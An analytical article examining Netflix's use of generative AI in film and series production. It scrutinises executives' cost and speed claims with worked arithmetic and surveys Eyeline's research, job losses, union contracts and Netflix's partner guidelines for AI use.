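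POV Magazine describes the AI material as brief sequences of crowds and stock-style footage that accompany the interviews, and argues that viewers would have little reason to wonder how it was made. That fits the view that documentaries suit generated video. It also means that viewers can't reliably find the 17 minutes by watching the series closely. Only the production's shot list would show which images those minutes include.

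### InterPositive, Eyeline and the animation lab

Sarandos told analysts in Netflix's July 2026 earnings interview that the company had other generative AI tools besides InterPositive, and named Eyeline and "our animation lab". He said the three were "all working together to drive innovation", but didn't link any of them to a particular title. Netflix's effects contractors can also use tools from outside suppliers, so these three groups may not account for most of the roughly 300 titles.

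The newest of them is InterPositive, which the actor and director Ben Affleck founded to develop AI tools for filmmakers. Netflix announced its purchase of the company in March 2026, and its April letter to shareholders (2026) confirms that the acquisition took place in the first quarter. In the letter, management wrote that generative AI could make content, Netflix's largest area of spending, "even more impactful", and that the purchase would speed this up.

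The cash flow statement for that quarter shows a total of $585.7 million for acquisitions, which doesn't by itself establish what Netflix paid for InterPositive. A purchase price can also include shares or later payments, which would not appear in that quarter's cash figure.

The dates limit how much InterPositive can have contributed to the three named productions. *Glory* had finished filming about ten months before Netflix announced the deal, and viewers could watch it by 1 May. *Brasil 70* followed four weeks later. Effects on a series of that size take months, so most of the work on both had probably begun before InterPositive joined Netflix. InterPositive may have worked with Netflix before the purchase, or helped with late fixes, but Sarandos said in July that it was "early days". For now, InterPositive is better evidence of Netflix's plans than of how crews made the titles it counted.

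Eyeline has a longer history with Netflix, which agreed in 2021 to buy Scanline VFX, the effects business that Eyeline Studios then belonged to. Eyeline delivers shots and publishes research. Its credit on *Brasil 70* is evidence that it did effects work on a finished series, and Eastern Eye reports that Netflix worked with it on the AI-assisted building collapse in *The Eternaut*. Its research papers show what its staff can do under test conditions, but crews may not use the same methods.

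One of those papers, *Go-with-the-Flow* (Burgert, Xu and colleagues, 2025), addresses the problem of control by changing the random noise from which a video model starts. Normally the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next. The researchers calculate a guide video's optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each part of the picture moves between frames, and move the noise in the same way. If a ball travels ten pixels to the right, the noise underneath it does too. After further training on examples prepared this way, the model generates objects that move with the noise.

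But stretching or squeezing noise spoils it for a diffusion model, which requires each pixel's noise to be independent of its neighbours' and to have the same average strength. If the movement squeezes four pixels into one, averaging four independent values that each have a variance of 1 gives a variance of only 1/4, which is too weak. Dividing their sum by 2, the square root of 4, instead of by 4 keeps the variance at 1. When one pixel spreads over several, copying its value would make neighbours identical, so the method has to add fresh randomness. The researchers' algorithm handles both cases and runs fast enough for real-time use.

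Burgert and colleagues changed only the noise, so they did not have to redesign the video model. An artist can cut an object out of a still, drag it roughly across the frame, and have the model turn that crude animation into natural movement. The artist can also use the method to specify a camera move or copy the motion of one video into another. In their experiments and user studies, the researchers found that it controlled motion better than competing methods while preserving the quality of individual frames. In the stadium example, an artist could use it to make the generated stands follow the camera's path, but it would do little to keep a particular spectator's face the same.

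A second Eyeline paper deals with lighting, which compositors otherwise have to match by hand. For *DifFRelight*, He, Clausen and colleagues (2024) filmed performers' faces under even lighting and then with one lamp lit at a time. They trained a diffusion model on these pairs to turn an evenly lit picture of the same performer into one lit from a chosen direction. The results reproduce effects that are hard to paint convincingly, including reflections in the eyes and light passing through skin. The method requires a special recording session with each performer, so it could suit the star of an expensive film but would not help with a crowd of 10,000 strangers or old footage of someone who has died.

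The animation lab is the hardest of the three to identify. It is likely INKubator, a unit Netflix was hiring for in May 2026, though Sarandos did not use that name in his answer. Lang reports that Netflix described it in job advertisements as a "GenAI-native animation studio" that would make shorts and specials with experimental AI methods. Netflix later called it an artist-led incubator for developing stories from its existing properties, and said that films from Netflix Animation Studios would continue to use traditional techniques.

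The effects crews on *Brasil 70* add generated elements to scenes with real actors, but an animation studio built around generative AI would have no camera footage to work from and would have to keep its characters consistent from shot to shot. Job advertisements indicate what Netflix hoped to build, but they don't show that the methods work or that the unit has finished anything.

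## The claim that generative AI makes production faster and cheaper

Netflix's case for lower costs rests mostly on the 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment*. Sarandos said in Netflix's July interview that crews had made it "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options". A year earlier, he had made a bigger claim about the speed of producing the building collapse in *The Eternaut*. Both claims are brief spoken remarks by an executive of the company that commissioned the work, and neither came with a budget or schedule.

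### The 17 minutes of *The American Experiment*

Sarandos gave two ratios but no dollar amounts. His description would fit footage that cost $500,000 instead of $1 million, or $5 million instead of $10 million. A saving of $500,000 would matter to the producers of one documentary but very little to a company that spends about $20 billion a year on programming.

He also did not say whose costs fell. If Netflix pays a fixed price for a set of shots, the effects company keeps whatever it saves by using AI, at least until it bids for the next job. If Netflix pays the company's costs plus a fee, Netflix gets most of the saving immediately.

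Netflix measured the saving against "previous options", which could mean several things. As an example with invented prices, suppose a documentary needs a battle from 1777 and the AI version costs $1 million. A digital battle made by older methods might cost $2 million, extra filming days with re-enactors $1.2 million, and moving a camera slowly across an old engraving, a familiar solution in history documentaries, $50,000. The AI version would be half the price of the digital battle, a sixth cheaper than the re-enactors and 20 times the price of the engraving.

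Sarandos probably had something like the digital battle in mind, since it would look the most similar. Even so, the older price was almost certainly an estimate, because a studio wouldn't pay to make the same 17 minutes twice. Such an estimate is hard to check and could easily be too high, since no one intends to order the work.

"Twice as fast" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to calendar time, from order to delivery, or to hours worked. Suppose older methods would have taken ten artists 20 weeks, or 200 artist-weeks. Twenty artists might deliver the same shots in ten weeks, which is twice as fast but saves no labour. Five artists with a better tool might take 20 weeks, which halves the labour but doesn't bring delivery forward. If the original ten artists finish in ten weeks with the tool, time and labour both fall by half.

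That last case fits Sarandos's description best. If it is what happened, his two ratios measure nearly the same saving, because wages make up much of the cost of effects work. A team of the same size that works half as long will cost roughly half as much.

Sarandos did not say whether the cost included developing the tools. A production's budget would normally cover software licences and computing time, but not the purchase of a company that makes AI tools. Chief financial officer Spencer Neumann told analysts in April that Netflix had included the InterPositive acquisition in its forecast of deal-related costs, which it records as operating expenses (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Gerut reports a price of up to $600 million. At $600 million, Netflix would have to recover $120 million a year to break even in five years.

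InterPositive may have had no part in the 17 minutes. But the same difficulty arises with any tool a company builds for itself, because the first productions to use it look cheap if the development costs are in another department's accounts. Netflix's spending on technology and development rose 19 per cent in the first half of 2026, to $1.97 billion. That figure covers everything from search to advertising software, and Netflix doesn't publish how much of it goes on production tools.

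An estimate that leaves out failed attempts can also overstate the saving. Let *c* be the cost of a shot by older methods, *a* the cost of trying it with AI, and *p* the chance that the AI version is good enough to use. If artists redo every failure the old way, the average cost per shot is *a* + (1 − *p*)*c*. For example, if *c* is 100, *a* is 50 and *p* is 80 per cent, the average is 70, a saving of 30 per cent. A producer who looked only at the successful AI shots would calculate a saving of 50 per cent. At these costs, trying AI first is more expensive than never using it if fewer than half the attempts succeed.

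### The building collapse in *The Eternaut*

Sarandos made the earlier claim in Netflix's earnings interview on 17 July 2025. TVBEurope's *Netflix leadership discusses TF1 deal, reveals first use of GenAI VFX* quotes him as saying that, with AI tools, the crew completed the sequence "10 times faster" than it could have with conventional visual effects. In the same interview he called AI an opportunity to make films and series "better, not just cheaper".

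*Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show* (Shibu, 2025) gives the same tenfold figure. *Netflix production uses AI for cheaper and faster visual effects* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports the cost claim, that the sequence would have been too expensive for the show if only human effects artists had worked on it. All three articles rely on what Sarandos told investors, so they confirm that he made the claims but add no independent evidence for them. As reported, he gave a ratio for speed but not for cost, and "ten times faster" could mean ten days instead of 100 or one day instead of ten.

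Netflix's claimed speed-up fell from tenfold in 2025 to twofold in 2026, although video models improved a great deal in between. This is probably partly because the 2025 figure came from a single showcase sequence, the building collapse in *The Eternaut*, while the 2026 figure covers 17 minutes of documentary footage, which must include many shots, some of them awkward.

The rest may come from the steps that AI doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, describes this problem. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the remaining work unchanged, the job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. Suppose generating the picture replaces 40 per cent of the work on a shot and is ten times faster. The whole job then takes 0.6 + 0.04, or 64 per cent of the original time, so it is about 1.6 times faster. To double the overall speed, the same tool would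 have to replace about 56 per cent of the work.

To make a whole sequence ten times faster, AI has to replace at least 90 per cent of the original work, even if the tool works instantly. This is conceivable for a collapsing building. Traditionally, artists model the building, break it into pieces, simulate the falling debris and dust, and then wait for computers to render the result. A video generator can replace most of those steps. A tenfold gain is much less likely for a crowd behind an actor, because artists still have to separate the actor from the original background and fit him into the new one. Sarandos may also have compared only the time needed to make the picture, leaving out preparation, corrections and approval.

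A studio could test these claims fairly easily. It might take 40 planned shots and assign each at random to an AI team or a conventional team of similar experience. Random assignment matters because a supervisor who could choose would give AI the shots it handles best. The studio would record every hour worked and every bill until the director approved the result, including those for discarded attempts. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced which shot would then grade the quality, since a cheaper shot that looks worse isn't a like-for-like saving.

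### When a cheaper shot adds to spending

Cheaper shots don't always reduce what a production spends, because it might not have made those shots without AI. Suppose a shot costs 100 by older methods and 50 with AI. A production that would have made the shot anyway saves 50, but one that would have left it out spends 50 more.

| Without AI, the production would have | Spending without AI | Spending with AI | Change | Effect on the film |
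|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the same shot by older methods | 100 | 50 | −50 | None |
| Made a simpler shot for 20 | 20 | 50 | +30 | A better shot |
| Cut the shot | 0 | 50 | +50 | An extra shot |

A production saves money only if it would have paid for the same shot anyway. The other two spend more and get a fuller film, which may well be worth having.

Most productions would use AI both for shots they would have made anyway and for shots they would otherwise have cut. If a shot costs 100 without AI and 50 with it, and a share *q* of the AI shots would have been made anyway, the average change in spending is 50 − 100*q* per shot. With ten AI shots, spending stays at 500 if the production would have made five of them without AI, but rises from 300 to 500 if it would have made only three. In the second case, the company can truthfully report that AI halved the cost of every shot, even though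 its total effects bill rose by two thirds.

Netflix said that without generative AI, some productions, or many in Sarandos's version, would have dropped key shots. The more common that was, the less money Netflix saved. The building in *The Eternaut* seems to be a shot that the production would have cut or simplified, since Sarandos said the series couldn't afford the older methods. Finishing work ten times faster doesn't free any artists' time if nobody would have ordered that work otherwise.

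*The American Experiment* is harder to classify because Sarandos made both claims about the same footage. He said it had let Netflix expand the scope of the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before", then said it had cost half as much as previous options. If the producers couldn't have made all 17 minutes by older methods, Netflix didn't save half of what those methods would have cost. For example, the producers may have had a fixed budget that would once have bought eight and a half minutes and now bought 17, in which case the series has twice as much of this footage and Netflix has saved nothing.

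An extra shot still has value. A producer who would refuse to pay 100 for it but gladly pays 50 presumably thinks it is worth something in between. The net benefit is then roughly between 0 and 50, so crediting AI with the full 50 for every extra shot overstates the gain. These limits don't apply when a production runs out of money, because a director with a small budget might believe a shot is worth 200 to the film and still not have 100 to spend on it. Netflix funds the productions it commissions, so it could raise a budget if it thought a shot was worth the older price.

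### The effect on a $20 billion budget

Halving the cost of some shots does little to a total budget if those shots are a small part of it. For work that would have been made anyway, the calculation is

total saving (as a share of the budget) = share of spending affected × saving on that share.

Netflix has published neither share. The figures in this table are hypothetical except for the $20 billion budget.

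| Share of spending affected | Saving on that share | Total saving | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | $50 million |
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% | $80 million |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | $200 million |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | $1 billion |

In the third row, AI affects $400 million of spending, or about $1.3 million for each of the 300 titles. That would be plausible for series full of visual effects but far too high for a title that used AI only for a few planning sketches. The 2 per cent is only a convenient illustration.

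Much of the $20 billion is spent on things these tools can't make cheaper, such as the rights to show football games, fees for licensed films and the salaries of leading actors. Live programming accounts for about $1 billion of the total. The overall saving can't be larger than the share of spending the tools affect, so if they affect only shots that make up 2 per cent of spending, making those shots free would save only 2 per cent.

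A fuller estimate would also subtract the cost of the tools and of shots that productions would otherwise have cut. Suppose Netflix saves $200 million by halving the cost of $400 million of work, but spends $100 million on extra AI shots, leaving it $100 million better off in cash. Subtracting $120 million for a year's share of the reported InterPositive price turns that into a $20 million loss for the first year. These numbers are invented, and others could just as easily give a large gain, but the example shows how halving the cost of some work can fail to reduce total spending.

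Gerut puts Netflix's content spending at $16.2 billion in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, so reaching $20 billion would mean an increase of $2.9 billion in one year. If AI halved costs wherever it was used, Netflix would have to use it on 29 per cent of its content spending to offset that increase. Savings of the kind Sarandos described could slow the budget's growth slightly, but they are very unlikely to reverse it soon.

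The same arithmetic applies to broader forecasts from analysts and consultants. To cut the total cost of production by 30 per cent, for example, AI would have to halve the costs that make up 60 per cent of the budget, or save 30 per cent on everything, including the cast. Cheaper effects shots alone can't save that much, so forecasts on that scale depend on changes to filming itself, with fewer locations, sets and shooting days.

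### Reinvestment and profit margins

Sarandos said only that savings would "likely" go into more content. He expected this to increase "high quality engagement" and feed what he called a revenue and profit flywheel, in which better programmes attract and keep members, and the revenue they bring in pays for more programmes. He also said Netflix would get "more impact for every $ we spend", which could be true even if its budget keeps growing.

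For investors, it matters whether Netflix keeps a saving or spends it. At the midpoint of its revenue forecast for 2026, $51.2 billion, the target margin of 31.5 per cent gives an operating profit of about $16.1 billion. If Netflix saved $200 million and kept it, profit would rise to about $16.3 billion and the margin to 31.9 per cent. If it spent the $200 million on more programmes, the margin would stay at 31.5 per cent until those programmes brought in extra revenue. (In practice both effects would take longer, because Netflix spreads the cost of a title over several years.)

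Netflix would need about $200 million in additional revenue, an increase of 0.4 per cent, to earn as much from reinvesting the money as from keeping it. In a question during the July interview, Jessica Reif Ehrlich of Bank of America put the number of subscribing households at about 330 million, so the additional revenue comes to about 61 cents a year from each. Netflix has just raised prices in several countries and may not find that hard to achieve, but no one could tell whether a member had accepted a higher price because of something the reinvested money paid for, such as a slightly larger battle scene.

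Netflix may also have less choice about reinvesting than Sarandos suggested. Most effects companies work for several studios, and rivals can buy similar tools. If every streaming service can afford larger crowds and more elaborate battles, viewers will come to expect them, and Netflix will have to spend its savings to keep up. Sarandos called reinvestment "likely" but did not commit to it, and he gave no date or amount by which investors could judge whether it had happened.

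### Netflix's accounts for 2026

Analysts can look for a saving in Netflix's published accounts, which show the cost of programmes mainly as additions to content assets and content amortization. Additions to content assets are the cost of films and series that Netflix adds to its balance sheet as it makes or buys them. Content amortization is the later charge of that cost against profit. The calculations below use the cash flow and income statements in the July letter.

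| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to content assets | $7.39 billion | $9.77 billion | +32% |
| Cash paid for content (additions plus the fall in unpaid content bills) | $8.01 billion | $9.91 billion | +24% |
| Content amortization | $7.66 billion | $8.53 billion | +11% |
| Amortization as a share of revenue | 35.4% | 34.4% | −1 point |

Gerut describes the forecast rise of about 10 per cent in amortization as an increase in overall content spending, but cash spending is growing faster. A rise from $17.1 billion to $20 billion would be 17 per cent.

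These increases could have happened even if AI saved money, because total spending depends on how much Netflix makes as well as on what each programme costs. If AI cut the cost of every series by 1 per cent and Netflix made 15 per cent more of them, spending would rise by about 14 per cent. Netflix doesn't publish what it would have spent without AI, and if it reinvests everything it saves, total spending will be the same as if it had saved nothing.

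The last row shows that amortization fell by one percentage point as a share of revenue. Cheaper production could have this effect, but the share would have fallen even without AI. Sarandos told analysts that Netflix deliberately increases content spending more slowly than revenue, and revenue rose partly because of higher prices and advertising.

Timing makes the accounts even less informative. Netflix generally starts to amortize an original title when it becomes available to members, so savings on a series now in production will reach the income statement gradually after its release. Much of the amortization in the first half of 2026 belongs to titles finished before Netflix used these tools widely. Netflix had also already told investors that amortization would grow more slowly in the second half of 2026 than in the first, so a slowdown late in the year wouldn't be a sign that AI was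 saving money.

The saving might also be too small to show up in the forecast. Netflix expects to spend about 1.1 times as much cash on content as it records in amortization, which implies amortization of roughly $18 billion for the year. One percentage point of growth is therefore about $165 million. A forecast of "about 10 per cent" could mean anything from 9.5 to 10.5 per cent, and a $200 million saving spread over several years would fit within that range.

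The forecast also did not change as use of AI spread. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in January, forecast that amortization would grow by about 10 per cent and the operating margin would reach 31.5 per cent, and Netflix repeated both figures in July. It may have built the expected savings into its plans from the start, decided to spend them, or found them too small to mention.

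The third-quarter results in October did not settle whether generative AI was saving Netflix money. Stout's *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (2026) still put the content budget at around $20 billion a year, which is consistent with Netflix either reinvesting its savings or having none. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Q3 2026* (2026) reports a larger change in the operating margin, which rose to 34.6 per cent from 28.2 per cent a year earlier.

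More than half of that increase is unrelated to how Netflix makes programmes. Netflix explained in its *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that an unexpected expense from a tax dispute in Brazil had lowered the earlier margin, and that the company would otherwise have beaten its forecast of 31.5 per cent. Operating income for the 2026 quarter was $4.46 billion, about $190 million more than Netflix had predicted in July. That difference is almost as much as AI would save in a whole year if it halved the cost of 2 per cent of the budget.

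## The claim that generative AI gives artists better tools

Sarandos made his case about artists in the same answer as his case about costs. In Netflix's July interview he told analysts that "it takes great artists to make something great", that AI is not changing that, and that it gives film-makers better tools. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Great films and series need great artists.
2. AI does not change that.
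3. AI widens the range of what artists can make.
4. Artists and viewers therefore gain.

He stated the first two steps outright. The third rests on his examples of shots that productions couldn't otherwise have afforded, and he left most of the fourth unsaid.

### From better tools to better-off artists

Few people in the industry would dispute the first premise, and one Korean film offers it weak support. *Run to the West*, billed as the country's first fully AI-assisted feature, failed with critics and at the box office in 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, but plenty of films made without AI fail too. The premise also covers only great work. Many shots in an ordinary series, such as a harbour shown for three seconds during narration, need only be adequate.

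The second step is a fair description of 2026. The three productions Netflix named all had directors, and the two dramas had large casts. But Sarandos gave no reason to think that description will still be true in ten years, which matters to someone deciding whether to train as a matte painter.

Directors disagree about using generative AI. Guillermo del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for Netflix, has said he would "rather die" than use it, according to Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026). Steven Spielberg opposes AI "if it replaces a creative individual" but sees value in it in many disciplines, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), which also found that prominent film-makers were softening their tone. In August 2026 a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy published a framework in favour of human-controlled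 AI. The group included Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. Rushfield (2026), who took part in the talks, reported on them in *First Look*.

The third step has the best evidence. If a production could afford a stadium crowd only with generative AI, the technology gave its director a new choice. Research outside film also gives this step some support. In 2024 Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee published a study of more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Users who took up image generators produced about 25 per cent more work, and viewers were about 50 per cent more likely to mark a picture as a favourite. The subject matter of the average picture became less novel, although that of the most novel pictures became more so. These users chose to adopt the tools and mostly worked alone, so the figures are weak evidence about a paid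 effects crew working to a director's brief.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a film can need great artists and still need fewer of them. Suppose a stadium sequence once needed a supervisor, two senior compositors and twelve junior artists, and now needs the same three senior people and only three juniors. The work still depends on skilled artists, and the director may get a bigger crowd, but nine junior artists have lost their jobs. Sarandos's argument also doesn't establish whether the remaining juniors earn more for producing more, or less because so many others want their jobs.

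Total employment depends on three quantities:

hours of effects work = titles × effects shots per title × hours per shot.

Shots that productions would otherwise have cut do create work, but if AI halves the hours per shot, the number of shots has to double to keep the same people busy. If cheaper effects lead productions to use 30 per cent more shots each, and Netflix makes 10 per cent more titles, total hours still fall by 28.5 per cent (0.5 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 0.715).

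Supporters' best precedent is computer graphics, which put many model makers out of work in the 1990s but went on to employ far more people than model-making ever had. But effects employment grew then because studios, and later streaming services, kept ordering and spending more, and many of the new jobs went to people with different skills from those who had lost theirs.

Even if Netflix reinvested all its savings in effects, this would only partly make up for artists' lost wages. Suppose a shot used to cost 100, all of it wages, and now costs 50, of which 40 is wages and 10 is software and computing. A budget of 1,000 now buys 20 shots instead of ten, but pays 800 in wages instead of 1,000. "More content" could equally mean live sport, which employs very few effects artists.

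### Control, sameness and training data

Many artists worry that generated pictures will look alike. A model learns from a very large collection of existing images, so a vague prompt tends to produce a typical image, with golden light or mist over the battlefield. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were also more alike. Titles across a streaming catalogue could also start to look alike, although the experiment concerned text and its writers had none of the references or reviews that shape an effects shot.

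Netflix replies that film-makers remain in charge. In the company's statement announcing the InterPositive purchase, chief content officer Bela Bajaria said new tools should "expand creative freedom" without replacing writers, directors, performers or crew. Marketing-Interactive's *Netflix sets guardrails for AI use in content production* reports that Greg Peters told journalists in Japan the company wanted a creator-centric approach.

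Directorial control answers part of the objection, since a director with a strong idea can supply references, reject the typical result and send the shot back. But the artist may still lose control if they once designed a skyline and now pick one from twelve. A director with little time or money is also more likely to accept the first plausible version, and Netflix says the tools matter most for productions with those limits.

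The dispute over training data is harder to settle. Many image and video generators were trained on work whose makers neither gave permission nor received payment. Hollywood studios have made this complaint too, and Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney over it in June 2025. Netflix can answer that some of its tools, including InterPositive's, work from a production's own footage, which the production has the right to use.

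That is a good answer for a tool that learns only from such footage. More often, engineers adapt a general model, because the footage of one series is far too small to teach a video generator how water, cloth and faces move. Eyeline's researchers did this with an existing video model for their work on motion control. The adaptation may be entirely fair to the people on the production, but the original complaint still applies to the general model. To answer it fully, Netflix would have to say which general models its crews use and what their makers trained them on.

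### Jobs in effects and animation

Jobs in film and television have fallen sharply, but much of the fall came too early for generative AI to be the main cause. The Wall Street Journal reported that employment in Los Angeles County's motion picture industry dropped from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 at the end of 2024. Over those two years, writers and actors went on strike, streaming companies cut back their orders, and productions moved to places with better tax incentives. Netflix first used generated video in a finished series in 2025, with *The Eternaut*.

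Filming continued to decline after that. FilmLA, which handles location permits in Los Angeles, counted about 19,700 shoot days in 2025, 16 per cent fewer than in 2024. A shoot day is one crew's permission to film at one location for a day, so the figure measures location filming, not jobs or effects work. Still, fewer productions mean fewer shots for effects companies to bid on, whatever tools they use.

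Technicolor, the French group that owned the effects companies MPC and The Mill, collapsed in February 2025, putting thousands of jobs worldwide at risk. Its chief executive blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, the cost of separating from its former parent group and the drop in orders after the writers' strike. None of these explanations depends on AI, though managers have their own reasons for choosing which causes to cite.

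The best-known estimate of AI's effect on these jobs comes from the consultancy CVL Economics, which surveyed 300 executives and managers at American entertainment companies at the end of 2023. Three quarters said generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. CVL forecast that it would affect about 204,000 entertainment jobs over three years, with "affect" covering everything from redundancy to a merged job description. The Animation Guild and other artists' groups commissioned the study. The survey is good evidence of what managers expected. The forecast period is almost over, but a count of jobs in 2026 can't confirm the forecast, because the fall in production would have reduced the number anyway.

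A better design would compare people inside the same company. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this for the wider American economy in 2025, using payroll records from ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Their method controls for anything that affects a whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract.

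An effects company could supply the same kind of evidence. If orders fall, it should need fewer rotoscope artists and production coordinators. If AI is doing the tracing, the number of rotoscope artists should fall further than the number of coordinators, even at companies with full order books. The comparison would be imperfect because a slump reaches different departments at different times. No study of this kind appears to have been published for effects or animation, so the available figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of lower production.

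Some savings also affect workers outside the effects department. At a Netflix event during the Busan film festival in October 2026, the Korean director Kang Yun-sung said AI had saved around 40 per cent on his coming film *The Gulf of Aden*, partly through a more streamlined shoot. The A.V. Club objected that he did not mention the jobs involved, and a shorter shoot means fewer paid days for camera crews, drivers and extras. Netflix's layoffs that month are poor evidence either way, because many of the artists on its titles work for outside companies.

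Animation may be more exposed than live action, since artists make every frame. Lang argues that Netflix's July figure could make people sceptical of its assurance that Netflix Animation Studios will keep to traditional techniques, but notes that the company identified no animated productions among the 300.

### Union positions and the contracts in force

Unions have concentrated on consent, pay and notice, and have won the most for performers. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a particular performer, from a synthetic performer, which a generative model creates without copying anyone in particular. Synthetic performers became a public controversy in 2025 with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress".

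SAG-AFTRA's current contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. It includes a principle "strongly favoring human performances", and producers state that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). This statement of intent is weaker than a ban, and the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". However, a producer must show that value over both a union performer in person and a digital replica of one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that if the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned. That removes the simplest reason to use a synthetic performer, saving the actor's fee.

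The rules on replicas are firmer. Producers may not use a performer's replica to replace that performer during a strike, and they need an "articulable business reason" to scan someone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Members approved the contract with 91.4 per cent in favour, Screen Daily reported. British actors have taken a harder line on scanning. In an indicative ballot held by the union Equity in December 2025, more than 99 per cent of voters said they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure better protection.

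Extras have the most direct stake in "enhanced crowds". SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract barred studios from using replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required minimum number of them. It is less clear how the 2026 wording applies to a stand full of generated spectators who don't copy real people and have no role in the story.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept the terms it won after its 2023 strike, under which a company can't credit AI as a writer or require a writer to use it, and must tell writers if material it gives them was generated by AI. The new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, adds one requirement. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the union in writing, and the union can ask to discuss payment, according to the WGA's summary. The company doesn't have to agree to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's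 what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, but members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced in April.

Animation artists have weaker terms. Under the Animation Guild's contract, which lasts until July 2027, a studio can require artists to use generative AI, but it has to tell them, and they can ask to discuss alternatives. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee publicly opposed the deal, largely over AI, but about 76 per cent of voters accepted it. The guild belongs to IATSE, the union for film and television crews, whose main Hollywood contract also runs to July 2027. That contract bars employers from making workers write AI prompts in a way that displaces someone the contract covers.

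Most effects artists work for independent companies without a union contract. IATSE won its first vote among effects workers at a major studio in September 2023, at Marvel. Hollywood editors and sound crews usually do have a union contract. Effects artists therefore have the least protection, even though Netflix says generative AI work is heaviest in their department.

The claim is weaker still outside Hollywood. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* notes that Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them not covered by Hollywood's contracts. Local unions and labour laws may cover productions such as *Glory* and *Brasil 70*, but for many crews the main common standard is Netflix's own guidelines.

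### Netflix's rules for production partners

Netflix published its guidance in its partner help centre in August 2025. The five core principles were unchanged that November, when the software developer Simon Willison quoted them word for word (Willison (2025)), and no later revision of them appears to be public.

A partner starts by telling its Netflix contact what it intends to do, then checks the plan against the five principles, which TV Technology reproduces in full. In plain terms they are:

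1. The output doesn't copy recognizable features of material the production has no right to use.
2. The tool doesn't store, reuse or learn from what the production puts in or gets out.
3. The crew uses a secure business version of the tool where possible.
4. The generated material is temporary and stays out of the finished programme.
5. Nobody uses the tool to replace or create performances, or to do work a union contract covers, without consent.

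If all five hold, giving notice may be enough. If the partner answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them, it has to ask Netflix for guidance before going ahead and may need written approval. Some uses always need more than notice.

| Proposed use | What Netflix asks for |
|---|---|
| Research pictures, storyboards and other temporary material | Notice, if all five principles hold |
| A generated prop or background in the finished programme | Early notice and written approval |
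| A main character, key visual element or setting central to the story | Written approval |
| Putting unreleased scripts, images or personal data into a tool | Explicit approval |
| Training a model on another artist's work | Legal clearance |
| A digital copy of a real performer's face or voice | Documented consent, union requirements where they apply, and written approval |
| Invented footage that viewers could take for a real event | Avoid it |

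Netflix's partners can get permission to use generative AI in finished work, although the fourth principle in its rules treats temporary use as the normal case. Early coverage made the rules sound stricter. Cartoon Brew concluded in 2025 that AI could help with concept art and storyboards "but not with finished designs or performances". By July 2026 Netflix was promoting generated crowds and battles in finished programmes, so it must have been willing to approve such uses if its partners followed the rules.

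Netflix is especially careful with confidential material. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* notes that Netflix recommends tools covered by its own business agreements, for extra security. The principles forbid output that copies other people's work and bar partners from training models on that work without clearance, but they don't address what a supplier used to train an off-the-shelf tool. Netflix therefore protects its own scripts from becoming training data more thoroughly than it protects the work of outside artists. Creative Bloq's headline called the rules "a bit hypocritical", which seems fair on this point.

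Enforcement depends on partners reporting what they do, as copyright litigator Mark Lezama said in an interview summarized in his firm Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*. An effects company on a tight deadline may use a tool without telling anyone, and a generated patch of sky is hard to spot afterwards. Netflix has published no figures on approvals, refusals or breaches.

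### A mood board and an altered actor

Suppose a production designer on a drama set in the 1960s wants twenty pictures of hotel bars for a mood board, a collage that shows the director the intended look. She describes the bars in her own words, uses a secure tool that doesn't learn from her prompts, and plans to throw the pictures away once the set is built. She tells the production's Netflix contact and can probably start without a legal review.

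Small changes would alter the answer. If she pastes in a page of the unreleased script, she needs explicit approval. If she asks for the style of a named living photographer, she risks breaking the first principle. If the pictures replace sketches the production would have commissioned from a unionized illustrator, her answer to the fifth should be at least "unsure".

The director might also like one picture enough to want it framed on the set wall. It will then appear in the finished programme and need approval, even if it is out of focus. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* reports that Netflix wants to be told early about anything AI-generated on screen, including in the background, because it can raise legal, copyright and trust problems.

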